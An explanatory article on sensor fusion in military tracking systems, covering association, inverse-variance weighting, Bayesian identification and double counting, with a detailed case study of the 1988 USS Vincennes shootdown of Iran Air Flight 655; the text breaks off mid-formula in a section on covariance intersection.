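# Sensor Fusion in Military AI and the False Confidence of Fused Pictures

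## How separate sensor reports become one operational picture

Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors or other sources into one estimate of which objects are present, where they are and what they are. Armed forces use it to build an operational picture, the display of tracks that commanders and operators use to make decisions. A track is a system's running record of one object's estimated position, motion and identity. The reports behind a track may come from radar, cameras, intercepted radio signals, databases or IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code.

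*Upstream Data Fusion*, an overview from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (Newman and Mitzel, 2013), describes the statistical gain from combining independent observations and the geometric gain from combining sensors in different places. Dissimilar sensors can also make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, a radar may measure the distance to an aircraft when only an image or an intercepted signal reveals its type.

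A ship may rely on the combined picture to guide its missiles, as in the U.S. Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that joins the radars of ships and aircraft. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), by staff of the same laboratory, describes how a ship can use another unit's radar data to guide a missile to an aircraft that its own radar never acquired. The Navy fielded the network in 1998, according to *Detection Systems Information Fusion* (Bath, Boswell and colleagues, 2005), and the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, lists versions for surface ships, E-2 radar aircraft and Marine Corps units. The Pentagon now wants to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, so that, as one supplier told Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025), a ship, a radar and an interceptor "can all see the same picture and respond as one."

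Fusion also discards information at every step, which makes the result easier to act on but harder to check. A fused picture can indicate more confidence than its inputs justify and obscure which of them is wrong, old, missing or counted twice. The example of one aircraft approaching a group of warships, within range of two of their radars, shows where this happens.

### Detection, registration and association

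Each radar picks up the aircraft's echo along with electronic noise and echoes from waves and coastline. Its processor reports a detection only where the signal exceeds a threshold. Newman and Mitzel explain that designers set this threshold fairly high because they tune each sensor to perform well by itself, with few false alarms and a manageable load of data. If the aircraft's echo is faint and stays just below the threshold at both radars, neither reports anything, and no later step can recover the two near-detections. Processors usually also discard data they classify as corrupted, although such data can sometimes support or contradict another sensor's measurements.

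If both radars detect the aircraft, their reports need registration, which aligns the sensors' positions, directions and clocks to a common reference so that a computer can compare the reports. CEC's engineers call this step "gridlock". The network's processors calculate the alignment from local and remote measurements, and a cesium clock in each unit helps keep the network synchronized to within microseconds.

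Sensor pointing and timing must be precise because a pointing error of a tenth of a degree displaces an aircraft 100 km away by about 175 m, and a clock error of a tenth of a second displaces one flying at 250 m/s by 25 m. Both errors shift successive reports in much the same way, so they do not look like noise. Once the system has converted a report into common coordinates, a displaced position looks like any other, and the original direction and time stamp, which might have revealed the error, are often lost.

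The next step is association, which means deciding whether two reports refer to the same object. Roughly, the computer predicts where each existing track should be at the time of the new report, measures the gap in units of the sensors' reported errors, and picks the track that fits best. IFF replies go through a similar process. CEC treats them as measurements that feed the same composite track as the radar data, so it must match a reply to the right aircraft before the reply can help identify it.

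Association, the matching of sensor reports to tracks, can discard uncertainty abruptly. In *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, an account of identification software from Airbus, Bodenmüller (2018) notes that for many sensors association ends in a final hard decision. A report that fits one track only slightly better than its neighbour then counts in full for that track, and later steps don't take the near-tie into account. The Applied Physics Laboratory's software for ground targets instead keeps several competing associations and updates the likelihood of each as reports come in, so that the correct one can emerge over time. This takes more computing and, more problematically, accurate models of every sensor's errors.

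Bad association can outweigh the benefits of fusion. *Fusion of sensors with dissimilar measurement/tracking accuracies* examines a cluster of targets that one sensor can separate and another cannot. Under certain conditions, the fused track performs worse than either sensor alone. A plausible mechanism is that the association algorithm assigns the coarse sensor's single report for the whole cluster to one aircraft, which pulls that aircraft's track sideways. Fusion can fail in this example even when neither sensor malfunctions, and the paper's remedy is to change the association algorithm.

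### Estimating position, and the effect of an unreported bias

If association has gone well, the system holds two measurements of one aircraft and has to merge them. Consider position along a single line. Radar A has a standard deviation of 10 m and radar B one of 20 m. These figures are their stated errors, the uncertainty that a sensor or fusion system claims for its own estimate. The standard method is the inverse-variance rule, under which each measurement receives a weight proportional to one divided by its variance (the square of the standard deviation):

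weight of A = (1/σA²) / (1/σA² + 1/σB²)

fused variance = 1 / (1/σA² + 1/σB²)

Radar A has a variance of 100 m² and radar B a variance of 400 m², so their inverses are 0.01 and 0.0025. Radar A therefore gets a weight of 0.8 and radar B a weight of 0.2. The fused variance is 1/0.0125, or 80 m², which gives a standard deviation of 8.9 m. This is more precise than radar A's 10 m, even though radar B is only half as precise as radar A.

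CEC applies the same principle when it weights each input to a composite track by its measurement accuracy. It uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the aircraft's position from its earlier motion and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller stated error. When one radar temporarily loses the aircraft, measurements from the others keep the track updated, whereas a ship on its own would have to extrapolate.

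The second formula contains no measurements. It computes the fused variance from the stated errors alone, so two reports 5 m apart produce the same variance as two reports 500 m apart. The rule is optimal if the stated errors are correct and the sensors' actual errors average out to zero and are independent of each other, but it provides no way to check whether these conditions hold.

If radar B has an unreported bias of 60 m, perhaps from poor registration, the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2. Such a bias is a silent fault, meaning an input error that the source does not report and the fusion system does not detect. The fused position is off by 0.2 × 60, or 12 m, on average. Its root-mean-square error, which counts both scatter and bias, is the square root of 80 + 144, or about 15 m, but the stated error is still 8.9 m.

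| Estimate | Stated error | Average offset | Actual root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar A alone | 10.0 m | 0 m | 10.0 m |
| A and B, both as stated | 8.9 m | 0 m | 8.9 m |
| A and B, with an unreported 60 m bias in B | 8.9 m | 12 m | 15.0 m |
| A and B, with B's stated error raised to 63 m to allow for the bias | 9.9 m | 1.5 m | 9.9 m |

In the third row, the fused estimate is less accurate than radar A alone but has a smaller stated error. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval contains the true position only about 73% of the time. More data of the same kind would make the mismatch worse. For a stationary object, a hundred such pairs of measurements would reduce the stated error to below 1 m but leave the 12 m offset unchanged. For a manoeuvring aircraft, the filter gradually discounts old measurements, so the stated error stops shrinking sooner, but the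 offset persists.

With these two radars, fusion makes the estimate worse than A alone once the bias exceeds about 22 m, the square root of 100 + 400. That is also the standard deviation of the gap between the two radars' reports when nothing is wrong. A 30 m bias would therefore do harm, yet a 30 m gap between A and B would look unremarkable on any single occasion. Consistency tests are more likely to expose the bias because they compare such gaps with the stated errors over many reports.

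### Estimating identity

Positions can be averaged; identities cannot. An aircraft is hostile or it is not, and each report makes one answer more or less probable. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest to follow in the form of odds:

odds after the reports = odds before the reports × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If 5 of every 100 aircraft in an area are hostile, the odds that a detected aircraft is hostile start at 1 to 19. Suppose the aircraft gives no valid reply to an IFF query. If 95% of hostile aircraft and 10% of all others would fail to reply, the likelihood ratio is 9.5, and multiplying the odds by it gives 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. The aircraft is also flying outside the civil airways. If 80% of hostile aircraft and 10% of others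 do so, the ratio is 8 and the odds rise to 4 to 1. Together, the two inconclusive reports have raised the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 5% to 80%.

NATO has standardized a procedure of this kind, and Bodenmüller describes how it works with many categories at once. Each source makes a declaration, such as "reply received". A table prepared in advance gives the probability of that declaration for each type of object. The system translates these probabilities into common categories, such as own forces, enemy forces and non-aligned, each civil or military. It multiplies the translated values category by category, then factors in the prior expectation, which the standard calls the force mix ratio.

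The answer depends heavily on numbers that no sensor measured that day. If bad weather has pushed 40% of harmless aircraft off the airways, the likelihood ratio for leaving the airways falls from 8 to 2, and the probability that the aircraft is hostile is 50%. A system with the old table still computes 80%. If instead only 1 aircraft in 100 is hostile, the original two reports yield 43%. The procedure can adjust to some such changes by switching tables, for instance when a radar is being jammed, but a person or another system first has to detect the jamming.

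Multiplication also assumes that the reports are independent given the aircraft's true identity. If they share evidence, the product overstates that evidence's weight, an error known as double counting. The 2009 edition of NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* has a chapter on fusion options for dependent sources.

Some of the inputs are less reliable than their role in the calculation suggests. For ships, Bodenmüller uses the Automatic Identification System, a civilian collision-avoidance service in which vessels broadcast their own details. If no intelligence database is on board, the software reads three digits of the vessel's broadcast number, infers the country of registration, and looks up that country's allegiance in a simple list. He warns that senders can easily falsify the broadcasts. The system alerts the operator when one source makes a category very likely and another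 makes it very unlikely, or when the combined evidence conflicts with the prior expectation. A false broadcast that conflicts with neither the other sources nor the prior expectation would not trigger an alert.

The last step turns the probabilities into a label such as friend, neutral, suspect or hostile. Bodenmüller's system weighs the penalty for each possible mistake by its probability and proposes the label with the lowest expected penalty, which may not be the most probable category. Take the aircraft with an 80% probability of being hostile and some invented penalties: 100 for calling a harmless aircraft hostile, 50 for calling a hostile one neutral, and, for the label "suspect", 10 if the aircraft is hostile and 20 if it is harmless. "Hostile" then has an expected penalty of 20, "neutral" 40 and "suspect" 12, so the system proposes "suspect". In a period of tension, a commander might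 raise the penalty for treating a hostile aircraft as merely suspect from 10 to 40. The expected penalty for "suspect" then rises to 36, and the proposal changes to "hostile" even though the evidence is the same.

Bath and colleagues wrote in 2005 that people still made most military identification decisions, with automated systems supplying an input. One reason they gave was that people can use information that arrives in no fixed format, such as a voice report of a roadblock, while an algorithm can use it only after somebody has put it into mathematical form.

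### What reaches the display

The operator's screen now shows the aircraft as a position, a direction of motion and an identity. It does not show the faint echoes, rejected associations, separate measurements, likelihood ratios or costs. The operator can retrieve some of this. CEC's display lets operators at most stations inspect which sensors contribute to a track, the track's history and the identification rules in force. These details are part of the track's provenance, the record of where information came from, when it was collected and what was done to it.

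A track's provenance is more easily lost between systems than within one. CEC makes its composite tracks available to older tactical data links, including Link 16, the radio network many NATO units use to exchange tracks. Bodenmüller points out that units exchanging identities over such links send only the final result, so the receiving unit cannot assess what the identification was based on. For example, a ship that receives only "hostile" cannot tell whether the sender was 80% sure during a period of tension or 99% sure in peacetime. He prefers to send the likelihoods themselves, which would let the receiver apply its own prior and its own judgement of how serious each kind of error would be.

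A single symbol can also hide the age of the data behind it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a civilian textbook, describes a drone whose object detector processes about 30 images a second while its three-dimensional map updates about twice a second. Each component uses the latest output of the others, so the drone combines inputs that differ in age by a fraction of a second. The difference can be far longer for the database records in a targeting platform such as the U.S. military's Maven Smart System.

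CEC gives every unit the same measurements and algorithms, so each builds a nearly identical copy of what the U.S. Navy's *CEC* (2021) fact file calls a "single integrated air picture". One designated unit can enter identification rules based on speed, position relative to borders and airways, and IFF replies, and every other unit then applies them. This prevents ships from holding conflicting versions of events. But if a rule or measurement is wrong, the ships will tend to be wrong together, so a captain who sees the same label on three other ships learns very little about whether it is correct.

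### Fusing raw data, features or decisions

Engineers can choose the stage in this chain at which to combine the sources. Llinas, Bowman and colleagues (2004), in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, credit Belur Dasarathy with a scheme that separates the data, feature and decision levels. Data-level fusion merges raw signals before any sensor has registered a detection. Feature-level fusion merges properties that each sensor has extracted, such as an object's outline or the frequency of its radar. Decision-level fusion merges finished conclusions. If one source classifies an aircraft as a fighter and another classifies it as an airliner, the system must resolve the conflict with little information about how close either classification was.

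Fusing sensor data earlier preserves more information. In the approach that Newman and Mitzel advocate, software takes each sensor's data before the normal detection threshold and applies a much lower one. This lets through many more false alarms, but fusion removes most of them because other sensors' data don't corroborate them. A real target that is faint to every sensor may still appear if the combined data support it strongly enough. Newman and Mitzel report successful live demonstrations in 2004 and 2006, the later one against targets that used countermeasures, but they are describing their own laboratory's programme and give no detection or false-alarm rates for those trials.

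The approach makes heavy demands on communications and on reporting discipline. Each sensor's software must report only what that sensor measured, leaving out additions such as the terrain data that an ordinary product for human users would include. Otherwise the fusion process could count the same terrain data repeatedly, as if each copy were new evidence.

CEC takes a middle position. It shares individual range, bearing and elevation measurements, which preserve far more information than finished tracks, but a radar contributes only once it holds at least a tentative track. Even with that limit, each unit in the 1995 version needed a processor with 30 microprocessors, and the designers had to add filtering because a rate of false tracks that one ship could tolerate was too high for a whole network. Neural networks can make it harder to locate where fusion happens. Gammelli and colleagues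 describe a shift towards end-to-end models that learn to map sensor inputs directly to actions, which blurs the boundaries between perception, estimation and planning. Such a model may have no separate association step for an investigator to examine.

A different classification sorts fusion by its subject matter. The Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a U.S. Defense Department committee, created the model that much of the field uses, and Llinas and colleagues define its main levels as follows. Level 0 estimates signals and features, here the radar echo. Level 1 estimates individual objects: the aircraft, its track and its identity. Level 2 estimates relationships, e.g., whether the aircraft is flying in formation with another. Level 3 estimates impacts, such as what an attack would do to the ships. (Level 4, process refinement, concerns the management of sensors and other resources.)

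The model does not require its levels to run in numerical order. Association and estimation take place at every level, and a system can run a Level 3 threat assessment directly on a Level 1 track. A misidentified aircraft can therefore trigger a threat warning without anyone having examined what it was doing in relation to others. The model's developers still discuss it, as in Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues' *Evolution of the JDL Model* (2023).

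### When a weak input limits the whole

A fused picture can be more accurate than its weakest input, despite the example of the biased radar. Radar B was the weaker sensor from the start, but without the bias, adding it still reduced the estimate's error from 10 m to 8.9 m. In the last row of the table, B has the same 60 m bias, but its stated error is raised to 63 m to allow for it. Its weight therefore drops to about 0.02, and the fused estimate's error is 9.9 m, slightly better than A alone. Similarly, a poor identity source with a correctly stated likelihood ratio of 1.1 moves odds of 4 to 1 only to 4.4 to 1, or from 80% to 81%.

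A weak input does little harm if its error is stated correctly and is independent of the errors in the other inputs. If the same navigation fault displaced radars A and B, they would agree with each other and both be wrong, and no choice of weights could correct them. A fused picture nearly always contains some bad data, so the useful check is whether each input's stated error and the assumed independence between inputs still match reality when someone relies on the result.

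Some common decisions in war can be no more reliable than their weakest input. A decision to fire requires both the target's location and its identity to be correct, and a more precise location can't make up for a wrong identity. Averaging doesn't solve this problem because it works only when sensors measure the same quantity, so that one can compensate for another. If the location has a 95% chance of being correct and the identity has an 80% chance, the chance that both are correct is 76% if the errors are independent, and it cannot exceed 80% however the errors are related. Better radars might raise the 95% to 99%, but the limit would still be 80%.

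## The identification signal assigned to the wrong aircraft on USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the U.S. cruiser USS Vincennes had an accurate position for Iran Air Flight 655 but mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The plane, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, was climbing along a civil airway over the Persian Gulf. The crew shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

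*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructs the seven minutes between radar detection and missile impact. Rear Admiral Fogarty, whom U.S. Central Command appointed to investigate, relied mainly on magnetic tapes from Aegis, the combat system that connects the ship's radar, computers and missiles. The tapes preserved every track and the buttons that most operators pressed. He combined them with testimony, logs and radio recordings from the Vincennes and two frigates, USS Sides and USS Elmer Montgomery.

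The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats since 0643 GMT. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civil airfield. Standing orders required U.S. crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had that label almost from take-off.

### The seven minutes

Of the several IFF modes, Mode II is military, while any aircraft can reply in Mode III. Airbus had never delivered an airliner equipped for Mode II. From take-off to impact, the only identification code the ship's computer recorded from Flight 655 was Mode III 6760, which the Bandar Abbas tower had assigned to the flight. The table compares Fogarty's recorded positions, in nautical miles (nm) from the Vincennes, with what the crew reported.

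| Time (GMT) | Range and altitude | Crew's identification and reports | Radio warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 nm, 900 ft | "Unknown assumed enemy"; track number 4474 | None |
| 0648 | 44 nm, 2,500 ft | Track number changes to 4131 | None |
| 0649 | About 40 nm, 4,000 ft | No change | First on the military distress frequency |
| 0650 | 34 nm, 6,160 ft | An operator reports Mode II code 1100; crew label the track F-14 | First on the civil distress frequency |
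| 0651 | 29 nm, 7,000 ft | One officer calls out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft); the ship tells headquarters it intends to fire at 20 nm | Both frequencies |
| 0652 | 22 nm, 9,200 ft | Some operators later recall a descent beginning | Both frequencies |
| 0653 | 16 nm, 11,230 ft | Spoken reports of a descent begin at about 15 nm | Last on the civil frequency, from Sides |
| 0654 | 12 nm, 12,370 ft; impact at 8 nm, 13,500 ft | Captain turns the firing key at 0654:05 | Last on the military frequency |

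Five days earlier, ships in the Gulf had received an airline schedule that listed Flight 655's Sunday departure as 0620. That Sunday the flight left 27 minutes late, at 0647. The identification supervisor looked at the schedule when the track first appeared, but the printed times did not reflect the delay.

The radio warnings yielded little information either. According to the arrival briefing for U.S. ships, commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civil frequency, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. According to the *USS Vincennes Case Study*, the Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization that only one warning, sent by Sides 40 seconds before the launch, was unmistakably addressed to the airliner.

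### How a military code became attached to the airliner

The Vincennes had two ways of reading IFF replies. Its main computer queried aircraft automatically and matched each reply to a track. Operators could also query an aircraft by hand through a separate device, the Remote Control Indicator, which displayed replies from a limited area called the range gate. When an operator selected, or "hooked", a track, the gate did not follow the aircraft, so he had to move it himself.

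Fogarty concluded that the identification supervisor hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. The airliner covered about seven miles in that time at its recorded speeds, while the gate stayed near the airfield. The weather had also created a duct, a layer of air that carries radio signals unusually far along the surface. A military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could therefore have answered the query. The supervisor saw Mode II code 1100, which intelligence reports linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit.

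The computer did not make this association error. The tapes contain no Mode II reply for the airliner's track, even at the point where several operators later recalled seeing one.

The mechanism is well supported, but the sender of the signal remains unknown. Fogarty listed an F-14, an F-4 fighter and a C-130 transport as candidates. He also suggested that operators could have confused the C-130's actual code, Mode I 11, with Mode II 1100. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, based on leaks, reported that the C-130 was the source. The C-130 took off at about the time of the missile launch, four minutes after the F-14 announcement, so it could have caused the error only if its transponder was already on before takeoff.

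The crew had one chance to catch the mistake. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed data on air tracks, testified that he queried the aircraft again after the Mode II report and received only a Mode III reply, yet the aircraft remained labeled an F-14. The missing Mode II reply did not rule out a fighter, since Iranian fighters had approached U.S. ships in April without transmitting any code. But it meant the identification depended on a single reading that nobody had been able to repeat.

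### One track number, two aircraft

The numbers that ships use to refer to tracks may have been a second source of confusion. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474 over Link 11, the data link between the ships. The Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The computer on the Vincennes correctly merged the two reports under 4131 and dropped 4474.

At 0651 the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link and assigned 4474, the airliner's first number, which was now free, to a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the southeast. Anyone on the Vincennes who had noted that number earlier and looked it up now would have seen the strike aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

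Fogarty's timeline records the change of track number and the reuse of the old number. It also records that at 0652 an operator on the Vincennes hooked (selected) track 4474 for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. Fogarty did not conclude that this misled anyone. He ruled out a "track crossover", in which the data link gives two aircraft the same number at once, but that finding concerns track 4131 and does not rule out a human mix-up over 4474.

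The claim that Captain Will Rogers himself was misled comes from a later account, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. In it, Rogers asks for an update on track 4474 and hears that it is descending at 450 knots. The answer was true of Manchester's aircraft, which by then had that track number.

The speeds favour this account. Two operators remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, and the ship's own report after the shootdown gave 445. The airliner's highest speed in Fogarty's timeline is 385 knots, so the false figure fits the other aircraft far better. The timing fits less well. Track 4474 vanished from the ship's computer about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, at 0653:45 or earlier. Spoken reports of a descent began around then and continued until the launch, when the old number would no longer have produced any data. Reuse of the number can explain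 the wrong speed and perhaps an early impression of a descent, but not the later altitude reports. What Rogers saw cannot be determined from the tapes, because they do not include the actions at his console or at his two senior assistants' consoles.

### The recorded climb and the reported descent

Two independent measurements show that the airliner never descended before the missiles hit it. The ship's radar tracked a steady climb to 13,500 feet, and the altitude reports from the aircraft's own transponder rose to 12,900 feet three seconds before impact. Crew members on Sides also saw it climbing. (The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* cited officials who said that the Montgomery's radar agreed, but Fogarty found that the Montgomery never picked up the airliner.)

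The Vincennes nevertheless reported that it had engaged an aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. Fogarty traced one operator's memory of that figure to a real reading from about 33 seconds after impact, when the falling airliner passed through 7,800 feet.

That cannot account for what the crew said before firing. The main source of those reports was the tactical information coordinator. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have either called out ranges that listeners took for altitudes or swapped the two figures when reading his display. The coordinator's figures fit such a mix-up well. He reported a loss of 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate that results from reading miles as thousands of feet. He also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but the tapes show it at nearly 13,000. The ship did not record the internal circuit he used, so there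 is no further evidence.

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested a broader cause, "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously make the evidence fit what they already expect. This is plausible for a crew that was fighting gunboats and had just heard "F-14". But the two arrived after the hearings had closed, and their explanation would fit almost any misreading. It better explains why the error survived than why the coordinator gave those particular numbers.

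The correct altitude was available on several consoles. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats had it on his display but passed on the spoken reports instead. He told investigators, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence. It also differs from the 2024 USS Gettysburg case, where identification data were missing from the air picture.

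### A fault in the system or in the crew

If the system had caused the misidentification, the tapes should contain a Mode II code on the airliner's track, a false altitude or a switch between two tracks. They contain none of these. Observations from Sides and separate intelligence information agreed with the tapes on both the climb and the civil code, which makes a hidden sensor fault unlikely. This agreement matters because the Navy's own specialists analysed the tapes, and the Navy had a reason to defend an expensive system. Time reported suspicions in Washington that leaks about "human error" were meant to protect Aegis from criticism.

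The errors of association and reading were therefore human, but the equipment made them easier to make. An operator could switch to watching an aircraft while his IFF device was still set to receive signals from an airfield. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so he had to check a smaller display or rely on what others told him. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the gate follow the hooked track and consider adding altitude to the large screens. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

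Aegis applied rules that people had written in advance and used no machine learning. One rule labelled certain unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if they flew between 1,150 and 2,200 knots, several times the airliner's speed. No rule produced the label "F-14", which a crew member typed onto the screen. In his endorsement of the report, Crowe stressed that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

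### Why the wrong identity outweighed the correct positions

The radar measurements were accurate, but most of them could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter. According to Fogarty, an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots, and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400. Either could fly from Bandar Abbas towards the ship. Under Bayes' rule, such measurements have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so even a hundred would hardly change the odds that the aircraft was a fighter.

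The IFF code had a much larger effect, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the crew initially gives the aircraft a 10% chance of being an F-14, and 60% of F-14s would produce code 1100. If operators wrongly attach that code to an airliner in 0.6% of cases, the likelihood ratio is 100 and the probability of an F-14 rises to 92%. If the stationary gate and the radio duct raise the rate of wrong attachments to 20%, the ratio is 3 and the probability is 25%. The code is the same in both cases, but the chance that it came from somewhere else is different, and nothing on the operator's device indicated that chance.

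Altitude was the one radar measurement that might have corrected the mistake. If a steady climb is five times as likely from an airliner as from an attacking fighter, a correct reading would have lowered the 92% to 69%. If a descent is five times as likely from an attacking fighter as from an airliner, a false report of a descent raises the 92% to 98%. If the crew reported a descent partly because they believed the aircraft was an F-14, they were in effect counting the IFF code twice.

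The label also made ambiguous evidence look hostile. The ship detected no radar signal from the airliner, but an F-14 could approach with its radar off. The airliner was three to four miles from the centreline of a 20-mile-wide airway, which Rogers thought unusual because the airliners he had seen kept to the middle.

Crowe disagreed that the F-14 identification was critical. He argued that without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. His argument has some merit, since an unknown aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a gunfight and was not answering. But Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles and held back because no electronic emissions supported the identification, so he was still weighing what the aircraft was. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the last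 report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's computer. The wrong identity was probably not sufficient on its own, but it removed much of the doubt that might have led someone to check the altitude.

Commander David Carlson, on Sides, had similar data but, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner because it was climbing gradually and emitting no signals typical of an F-14. His position was easier because, by Fogarty's account, he also considered that the aircraft would not pass close to his own ship. He did not send his assessment to the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave Rogers a better picture. Carlson was right about the radar, but Rogers was relying on spoken reports that contradicted it.

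## Networked trackers that count the same evidence twice

The F-14 report aboard the Vincennes depended on a single reading that nobody could repeat. If three ships had passed that reading to Captain Rogers, it would have seemed much stronger, although the evidence would have been the same. Networked trackers are prone to this error because units send each other their conclusions, often without the evidence behind them. A unit can then receive its own report back from another unit and mistake it for independent confirmation.

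*Method and apparatus for fusing signals with partially known independent error components*, a U.S. patent by Julier and Uhlmann, describes how this could happen with reconnaissance photographs. The network node that handles the photographs reports an ambiguous feature on the ground. Other nodes summarize the report and add to it as they pass it on. A node that estimates troop positions then sends out a low-confidence warning that the feature could be a tank battalion on the move. There are many other possible explanations, but tanks would be important enough to justify a warning.

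The warning eventually reaches the photograph node, which checks its images and finds a feature that matches the warning. It has no record that the warning came from that image, so it reports tanks with high confidence. The troop node treats this as confirmation of its early hypothesis and calls for an aggressive response. No component has malfunctioned, and a search for duplicate messages would have found nothing, because the report changed form as it passed through the network.

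Returning reports are only one reason trackers have related errors. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, distinguish three causes. Trackers may share information by exchanging estimates or using the same sensor. Their sensors may have related noise, for instance because the sensors interfere with each other. Trackers that have never communicated may also make the same assumption about how the target moves. If two ships predict that an aircraft will fly straight and it turns, both predictions are wrong in the same direction.

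### Three reports from one source

Suppose the odds that an aircraft is hostile are 1 to 20, and three ships each report evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the reports are independent, the calculation is:

1/20 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 6.25, or a probability of 86%

If all three reports repeat one source, only the first should count:

1/20 × 5 = 0.25, or a probability of 20%

With the penalties assumed for a period of tension in the earlier identification example, the software would propose "hostile" if the probability that the track is hostile were 86%, and "neutral" if it were 20%.

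Bayes' rule gives the right answer in both cases if each new likelihood ratio takes the earlier reports into account. For the second report, the ratio is the probability of receiving it if the aircraft is hostile divided by the probability of receiving it if the aircraft is not, given that the first report has already arrived. A ship that only relays a message would relay it whether or not the aircraft is hostile, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

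Many real reports are only partly independent of each other. Three analysts who separately study the same photograph can catch each other's mistakes, but a shadow that looks like a missile launcher may mislead them all. If the second analyst's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the third's has a ratio of 1.5, they raise the probability that the launcher is real from 20% after the first report to 43%. These ratios are hard to estimate, and a display that lists three reports does not show them.

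### Shared errors in a position

Repetition has a similar effect on position estimates, but the error is in their stated precision. Two radars might each estimate an aircraft's position along a line with a variance of 100 m². If half of that variance comes from each radar's own noise and half from an error they share, perhaps because they rely on the same navigation reference, the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

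Averaging the two estimates reduces the variance of the separate noise from 50 to 25 but leaves the shared variance at 50, so the true variance of the average is 75. The inverse-variance rule, which assumes independent errors, gives a variance of 50. A nominal 95% interval based on that figure contains the true position about 89% of the time.

The mismatch grows with the number of sources. With ten such estimates, the rule gives a variance of 10, but the true variance is 55. The true variance can never fall below 50, because averaging does not remove an error that every source shares.

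If the estimates differ in quality, adding the weaker one can make the result worse. Radars A and B from the first example had variances of 100 and 400. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the usual weights of 0.8 and 0.2 produce an estimate with a true variance of 112, which is worse than A alone, although the calculated variance is still 80. When the correlation is known, the Bar-Shalom–Campo formula gives an exact solution, which in this case assigns B a weight of zero. Unlike in the earlier example with the biased radar, the variances given for both radars are correct, and only the assumption of independence is false.

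### Repeated exchange without new evidence

Communication alone can make the problem worse. Suppose units A and B each measure a stationary object's position once, with independent errors of variance 100 m². They take no more measurements but keep exchanging their latest estimates, and each unit fuses whatever it receives as if it were independent.

A sends its measurement to B, which combines it with its own and correctly calculates a variance of 50. B then sends the result to A, which fuses it with its original measurement and calculates a variance of 33. But B's result already included A's measurement, so A has counted it twice.

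| Messages exchanged | Stated variance (m²) | Actual variance (m²) | Stated standard deviation | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 m | 7.1 m |
| 2 | 33 | 56 | 5.8 m | 7.5 m |
| 3 | 20 | 52 | 4.5 m | 7.2 m |
| 4 | 12.5 | 53 | 3.5 m | 7.3 m |
| 10 | 0.7 | 53 | 0.8 m | 7.3 m |

After ten messages, the stated error is less than a metre, but the actual error is more than seven metres. The estimate is slightly worse than it was after the first message because the exchange has given one of the two equally good measurements more weight than the other.

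Even for a moving aircraft, where the filter discounts old data, the stated error can shrink so much that the tracker gives new measurements almost no weight. If the stated variance is 0.7, a new measurement with a variance of 100 gets a weight of less than 1%.

Forsling and colleagues simulate two vehicles that track a van approaching a junction and exchange their estimates. Fusion that ignores the correlations works fairly well at first, but when the van turns left, the fused track overshoots because the tracker has become too confident to respond quickly. They present only one run, although they consider it typical.

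### Covariance intersection

Julier and Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection for combining two estimates when nobody knows how strongly they are correlated. It is designed to produce a conservative estimate, one whose stated error is at least as large as its actual error in every direction. They argue that overstating an error is safer than understating it. For example, a chemical plant operator given an understated error may believe that a reaction is well within safe limits when it is not.

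For estimates x_A and x_B, the method computes:

P⁻¹ = ω P_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P_B⁻¹

x = P [ω P_A⁻¹ x_A + (1 − ω) P_B⁻¹ x_B]

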